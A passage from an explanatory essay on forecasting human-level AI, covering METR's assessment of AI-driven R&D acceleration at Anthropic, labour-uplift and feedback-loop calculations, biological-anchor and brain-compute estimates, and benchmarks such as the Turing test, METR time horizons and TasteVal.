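All these models rely on historical data from years when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) was the first detailed outside study of a company where AI does much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

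*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

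METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

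Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation no longer works once the newest internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

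Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

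The results also contradicted some expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its results.

### A late arrival of reasoning models

Anthropic's pace could have doubled for a reason other than AI doing the research. If nostalgebraist is right that each company sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, then Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, more than a year later. METR would then be comparing Anthropic's new pace with an unusually slow period.

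The industry-wide result fits this objection. When METR included models from all developers, progress since October 2025 was only 1.4 times as fast as before, as one would expect if OpenAI's earlier speed-up had already raised the baseline. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration it found across several measures to reasoning models. METR says the figure could also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

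The objection has problems too. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The objection therefore requires that Anthropic was late to use reinforcement learning heavily, not late to adopt it. Any speedup from catching up should also fade as Anthropic reaches its rivals' pace, but the newest internal models raised METR's estimate.

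METR's account allows that reasoning methods and research done by AI may both have contributed, with reasoning methods mattering more in late 2025 and AI's research mattering more since. Readers cannot separate the two effects using the published data, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The 1.4-times figure is a better guide than the 1.9-times figure to how much the whole frontier has sped up, and some of that increase may have nothing to do with AI doing research.

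### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation assumes that capabilities now improve twice as fast as before and that AI is responsible. Capabilities depend on effective compute, and AI researchers speed up only the software part of it. If normal growth is 1 and software supplies half of it, compute still contributes 0.5, so software must contribute 1.5 for the total to reach 2. That is three times its usual pace. If software normally supplies two thirds of the growth, it must grow 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow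 for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important in finding better software, with research output proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The final step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at twice the old pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary uplift is about 10 times, with wide uncertainty. This uplift is serial, meaning that it is as if every researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by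 hiring more people, no matter how many.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the calculation up to the squaring step, assuming software normally supplies half of all growth.

| Pace of progress due to AI | Required pace of software progress | Required labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 1.7× (80% of the rise to 1.9×) | 2.4× | 6× |
| 1.3× (80% of the rise to 1.4×) | 1.6× | 2.7× |

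The equal weight on labour and compute matters just as much. If labour had a weight of only one third, tripling software progress would take 27 times the labour instead of nine.

Direct evidence on researchers' productivity is mixed. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12× uplift, which is close to the estimate, but people tend to overrate such gains. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3× as fast, but the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4× to 2×. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI gave a serial acceleration of even 4×, the figure the company's staff gave in April.

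Kwa (2026) used the amount of code to estimate the uplift instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and the rest of research have equal weight, that implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.8 times, from coding agents alone. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. An uplift of several times is therefore plausible for late 2026, but the tenfold figure follows from Cotra's assumptions and has not been measured.

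### Whether the loop sustains itself

A tenfold uplift would make research much faster but would not necessarily cause an explosion. Anthropic was still adding chips and staff during METR's study, so the study does not show what AI would achieve with both held constant. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

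Cunningham and colleagues turned this requirement into a test. In Epoch AI's data, a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's capability score. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points also raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

To see whether AI had reached that threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and gave engineers no clear benefit. Even if the 4× uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April were correct, each point would add only about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. They conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, though they think the benefit of each point is growing.

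If the later report of 12× is comparable with the earlier one, the uplift tripled in about seven months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, models gained about eight points in that time, so each point raised labour by about 15%, right at the threshold. But if compute for experiments counts as much as labour, each point raised research effort by only about 7%, or less if Anthropic's scores grew faster than the frontier's. Based on these weak figures, the loop has become stronger but probably still can't sustain itself on fixed hardware.

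Even a loop that passed the test might pass it only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two necessary procedures each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. The whole process becomes less than twice as efficient, and further work on the improved part could save at most another 0.5 units. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other part too.

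The acceleration may also be confined to certain abilities. AI systems doing research learn most easily from work that a computer can check, such as making code faster or raising a benchmark score, and METR's finding of doubled progress applies only to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that these narrow abilities will accelerate first, perhaps with breakthroughs in mathematics and chemistry, while AI improves more slowly at work with no clear measure of success. Software progress could therefore speed up sharply on some tasks while AI remains well below human level on others.

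## Where human level lies on the curve

Premise 4 of the argument from software alone is that human level is a finite point on the curve. A forecaster who accepts this still has to define "human level" and estimate how much compute it would take to reach it. Forecasters can't determine either from measurements of past software progress, so they have looked to the human brain and, more recently, to the amount of work AI already does for its developers.

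### Four meanings of human level

People may call an AI system human-level because it matches a person's results on certain tasks, does so at the same cost, learns as much as a person from the same experience, or can do whole jobs. A system can meet any one of these standards and miss another.

OpenAI's o3 reached roughly human scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but at about $3,000 per task it cost far more than a person, who can usually solve one in a few minutes. GPT-5.6 Luna, on the other hand, answers PhD-level science questions for only 0.04 cents each. But those questions are multiple-choice, so they don't test other things a scientist has to do, such as deciding what to study, getting experiments to work and convincing colleagues.

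A system could also meet one of the other two standards without meeting the other. A program that learned exactly as well as a newborn child would meet the standard for learning, yet on its first day it would fail every task an adult can do. An AI accountant that ran a firm's books without help would meet the standard for doing a whole job, even if it had studied more accounts than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

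Each standard also depends on a different kind of progress. A company can lower the cost of its AI's work by improving the code that runs its models, without making any model learn faster. The compute efficiency gain relates most directly to results on given tasks.

### A level without a measured cost

Epoch AI and others measure software progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, so they can't measure it for a level that no system has reached. The efficiency curve for image classifiers begins with AlexNet in 2012 because researchers know how much compute AlexNet took. Nobody has trained an AI that can do every job a person can, so the curve for that level has no first point.

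The formula t = ln G / ln g gives the number of years to human level, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and G is the total gain still needed. We can estimate g from past models, but they don't provide a measurement of G. Extending the capability index doesn't solve this problem, because human level isn't marked on its scale.

The rate of algorithmic progress may not hold for human-level AI, which nobody has built. Ajeya Cotra made this point in 2020, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a classifier, because they can train one and check the result. They can reduce the compute needed for human-level AI only indirectly, by improving simpler systems and hoping that the same methods will help. Cotra added that halving this compute might require separate advances in vision, language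 and movement.

### How much the brain computes

The human brain is the only known system that performs at human level on everything people do. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks.

The estimate Carlsmith trusts most starts with signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing between 1 and 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives

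10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers learning, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

Other methods give a wider spread. Moravec's estimate for the retina, scaled up to the whole brain, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and the retina does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the main range is too low, because those networks may use more computation than necessary.

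Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The limit is not strict, because the brain may not work by such operations.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them may have been fast enough. Carlsmith estimates how much would be enough rather than the minimum, so better software might need less.

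It also assumes that somebody already has the right software. Modern developers get that software by training, which means running the system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Carlsmith therefore warns that computers fast enough to run human-level AI could exist long before anyone could train it.

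### The biological anchors model

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) also tried to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to the whole-job meaning of human level.

Cotra used six "biological anchors", each a different guess at how much computation would be needed to train such a model with 2020 software. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of their medians and weights.

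| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model as powerful as the brain that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
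| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is the probability that all six are too low. The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts words, but might take months for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

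She then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that chip prices would halve about every two and a half years, spending would double every two years after 2025, and software progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She capped the total gain from software at about 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. She put the chance of affordable transformative AI at 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

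Cotra's approach was a clear advance on Kurzweil's dates, which treated brain-scale hardware and the necessary software as separate problems. Training turns computation and data into software, so Cotra could put both problems on one scale. But the resulting range of answers was much wider, spanning 13 orders of magnitude.

### How slow software progress delayed the forecast

Cotra based her rate of software progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers, whose compute requirement had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because progress is easier on narrow tasks with clear scores than on general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

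Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions with measurements for 2020–2025 that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra assumed software efficiency would grow about 1.3× a year, but the measured rate was 3×. She expected effective compute as a whole to grow 3.6× a year, and it grew 10.7×. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three quarters of her underestimate of effective compute growth.

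A simplified calculation shows the effect on the date. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP was twelve orders of magnitude away. At 3.6× a year, closing that gap takes 21.6 years, which gives a date of about 2042. Correcting only the software rate raises growth to 8.3× a year and brings the date forward to 2033. Correcting everything else brings it forward by little more than another year. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow.

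Crox made the same correction in a later model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up research, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. That model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

The correction improves the estimate of the rate but does not test the anchors. Astral Codex Ten says the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is an impression. Nobody yet knows how much compute human-level AI requires. An anchor that is too high and a rate that is too fast could still produce a plausible date. The 3× figure also describes levels that models had already reached, so it may be wrong for one they had not reached.

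In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, mainly because she had come to think that less capable AI would be enough. She thought AI that could automate most AI research would soon produce AI that could do all remote work, and so would transform the world almost as quickly. Automating AI research might also require only short horizons, since many AI experiments give quick results.

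The Chinchilla study raised Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI, even though it showed developers how to train better models with the same compute, which should bring human-level AI closer. Her neural network anchors fix the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of any given size should train on more text. If she had fixed a target loss instead of a model size, her estimate would have fallen.

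### A worked example

The simplest version of the lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the training run for Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as a brain does by adulthood, so AI software clearly learns less from its computation than the brain does. Cotra's lifetime anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI, is 10,000 times larger than the brain's total, partly because machines that people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

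Suppose that current software also needs 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. Human level then takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If a company's largest training run is 10²⁶ FLOP, it falls short by a factor of 100. With no growth in compute, software progress closes the gap in

- ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years at 3× a year
- ln 100 / ln 6 = 2.6 years at 6× a year

The next table repeats the calculation with the brain's speed 100 times lower and 100 times higher, which covers Carlsmith's main range.

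| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Needed by current software (FLOP) | Shortfall | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10²⁶ | None | None | None |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 100× | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10,000× | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Doubling the rate from 3× to 6× a year saves 1.6 years in the middle row. At 3× a year, changing the anchor by a factor of 100 moves the date by 4.2 years, and the whole range of anchors spans more than eight years. Even if the rate could be anywhere from 2× to 50× a year, the wait in the middle row would vary by only 5.5 years, from 6.6 to 1.2.

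At 3× a year, a tenfold error in the target changes the timeline by only about two years, but estimates based on the brain can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or 27 years of software progress at 3× a year and 17 years at 6×.

The low estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP already looks doubtful, because Grok 4 had at least that much compute in 2025 and could not do most whole jobs. Either the brain performs more than 10¹³ FLOP per second, or Grok 4's software was more than 50,000 times less efficient than the brain.

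The waiting times also depend on premise 3, because they assume that software progress continues at the same rate while compute stays fixed. At 1.5× a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for progress at small scale, closing the 100-fold gap would take 11 years. If compute grew 5× a year alongside software progress of 3×, it would take less than two years.

### Learning from a human amount of language

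Language allows a rough comparison between human and machine learning without an estimate of the brain's speed. People read about three or four words a second, according to figures from Cotra that Epoch AI quotes. At that speed, someone reading 16 hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 30 years. At a more realistic four hours of language a day, the total is about 550 million.

A token is about three quarters of a word. OpenWebText, a dataset from the time of GPT-2, has 9 billion tokens, which is roughly three times as many words as a person could read in 30 years of doing nothing else. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 3,400 times as many words as that person, and nearly 14,000 times as many as someone who reads a more realistic amount.

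Under the Chinchilla balance, this gap closes more slowly than compute efficiency improves. The amount of text grows only with the square root of compute, so a method that cuts compute ninefold cuts the text only threefold. By this reasoning, software progress of 3× a year reduces the text needed by about 1.7× a year, and a 3,400-fold gap would take almost 15 years to close. At 6× a year, it would take nine years.

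Recent work on data is even less encouraging than this calculation suggests. Patel and Han found that six years of better datasets produced a 12-fold gain, which on the same assumption reduces the text needed by a factor of only 3.5. Much of that gain also comes from filtering, which requires developers to collect an enormous amount of text and then discard most of it.

Comparing models with people by word count is unfair to the models in some ways. People also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, and evolution has shaped their brains before they hear a word. Models also learn far more facts and languages than any person does. The comparison is still strong evidence that software has not reached human level, if that means learning as much as a person does from the same amount of experience.

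This may not delay the other kinds of human level much. In 2022 Cotra saw little sign that AI was becoming as efficient as people at learning new skills, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to be. Models that had learned programming inefficiently, from huge amounts of code, could first speed up AI research and then help find better ways of learning.

### Forecasts from the work AI already does

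The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses AI's effect on work at AI companies, rather than the brain, to locate human level. It asks how much AI already speeds up that work and how large the speedup would have to be for AI to replace the people doing it. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

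*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2×, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20×. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

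Changing one value at a time shows what drives the date.

| Change | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Automated Coder needs 32× uplift, the full model's median | 25 months |
| Current uplift is 4×, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 months |
| Current uplift is 1.2×, the upper figure from a METR study | 33 months |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |

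The position of human level mattered most in the calculation based on the brain, but it matters least here because plausible values for the target differ by less than a factor of two. The date depends instead on how much AI helps today and how quickly that help is growing. Both can be measured in principle, but the available figures come largely from surveys and small studies. The method's weakness is that its target is a single job, so forecasting human-level AI requires further assumptions about every other job.

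The group's full model converts the target into effective compute, then projects compute and software forward, with AI contributing more to the research as it improves. In August the three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

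METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from the assessment that AI was speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

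The early dates depend only partly on a software intelligence explosion. If AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) keeps improving at its recent pace without accelerating, the superhuman researcher arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating from the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The full model, limited to cases that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, has an earlier median of February 2027 because it also counts AI's help with further research. That median moves later if the cases must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

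The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on the same few months at one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. The step from automated AI research to all white-collar work is the hardest to check, because the evidence comes mainly from programming and AI research.

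Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous best, though with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

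The AI Futures Project has made forecasting errors in both directions. In August it judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Yet Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a move from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, and by August the median was November 2027. This shift of about two years in less than one year is a better guide to the forecast's uncertainty than the agreement between its methods.

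## What evidence would show that human level has been reached

A forecast of human-level AI is only useful if people can tell afterwards whether it came true. That is fairly easy for a narrow milestone such as the Automated Coder, because people can check whether a company still needs its human programmers. It is harder for human level in general, because each meaning of the term needs a different test. AI has already passed one test that many people expected to settle the question.

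### Imitating a person

One proposed test of human-level AI is the Turing test, which Kurzweil expected a machine to pass by 2029. In Alan Turing's original 1950 version, a person and a machine both try to seem human in typed messages, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the person.

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each conversation lasted at most five minutes, the length Turing had suggested. Some models got only brief instructions to seem human, while others also got the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human across 1,023 games.

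| System | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times in four, more often than a pass requires. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Judges identified the human correctly in 47% of games, wrongly in 44%, and were undecided in the rest, but there were only 36 games.

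The win rates did not settle the matter because they have little to do with what the systems can do. GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, yet it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with a persona, which gave it no new knowledge or skill. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human.

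Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. The result also depends on the judge, since a machine that fools one interrogator may not fool a more perceptive one. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at detecting differences between human and machine text.

Passing a short Turing test shows that an AI can stand in for a stranger in a brief chat, which matters for fraud and some customer service jobs, but it doesn't show that the AI could do a day's work. Longer conversations with expert, well-paid interrogators would be a harder test, but a failure would still be difficult to interpret, because a model can reveal that it isn't human by displaying more knowledge than a person would have.

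### Length of task

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring useful work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, the square root of 2 × 8. For some tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the collection has about 230 tasks and that a model typically attempts each one eight times.

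METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, which is the value of t at which p is 50%. If h is two hours and s is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

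The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

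A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for three days. METR timed people who were new to each task, like freelancers or employees in their first week, so an experienced employee might finish the same work much sooner. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

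Data from AI companies suggest that a time horizon based on tidy tasks is a poor guide to ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used capability scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete with 80% reliability. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam compared the companies' figures with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements of the same models, but the conclusion holds even if they are several times too large.

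People also fail at long tasks, so a 50% success rate does not mark human level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, instead looks for the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period, and the author expects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. Comparing models with people is the right approach, but the estimate is fragile. When the human and AI curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model greatly changes the task length at which they cross, and METR gives its data on human reliability little weight.

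### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

Measurement becomes less precise as models approach the longest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Cotra explains that there were far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans would need for the long ones were more often guesses. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate its limit.

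Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With only two people per task, one unusually fast or slow worker could change the result considerably. ErnestScribbler found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts too would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

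More money cannot solve the problem of work that has no automatic score. METR has started to include such work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a report on the results by *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and staff opinions are less exact than automatic scores, but designing useful tests is a normal part of AI research.

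### Judgement in research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight new problems in AI research to measure the experimental side of research taste, meaning how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and last up to five days.

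The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and chip time, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The researchers then compared the models with the expert who did best on each problem. If that expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

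Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the models' speed in reaching good results was improving faster than the quality of their final results.

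The experts were still better at some things. The strongest ones first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, so people and AI can both do well on these problems by combining and adapting known methods.

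The problems had fast, accurate scores, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores visible. The result still suggests that some of the model's advantage depends on having a clear target.

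TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it does not test whether AI can choose problems worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the researchers' choices, often getting the general direction right but not the specific methods. Using up to 17 times as many AI agents did not close the gap. A proposal that nobody followed could still be good, so the study is better evidence that AI chooses differently from people than that it chooses badly.

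### Easy questions and physical skills

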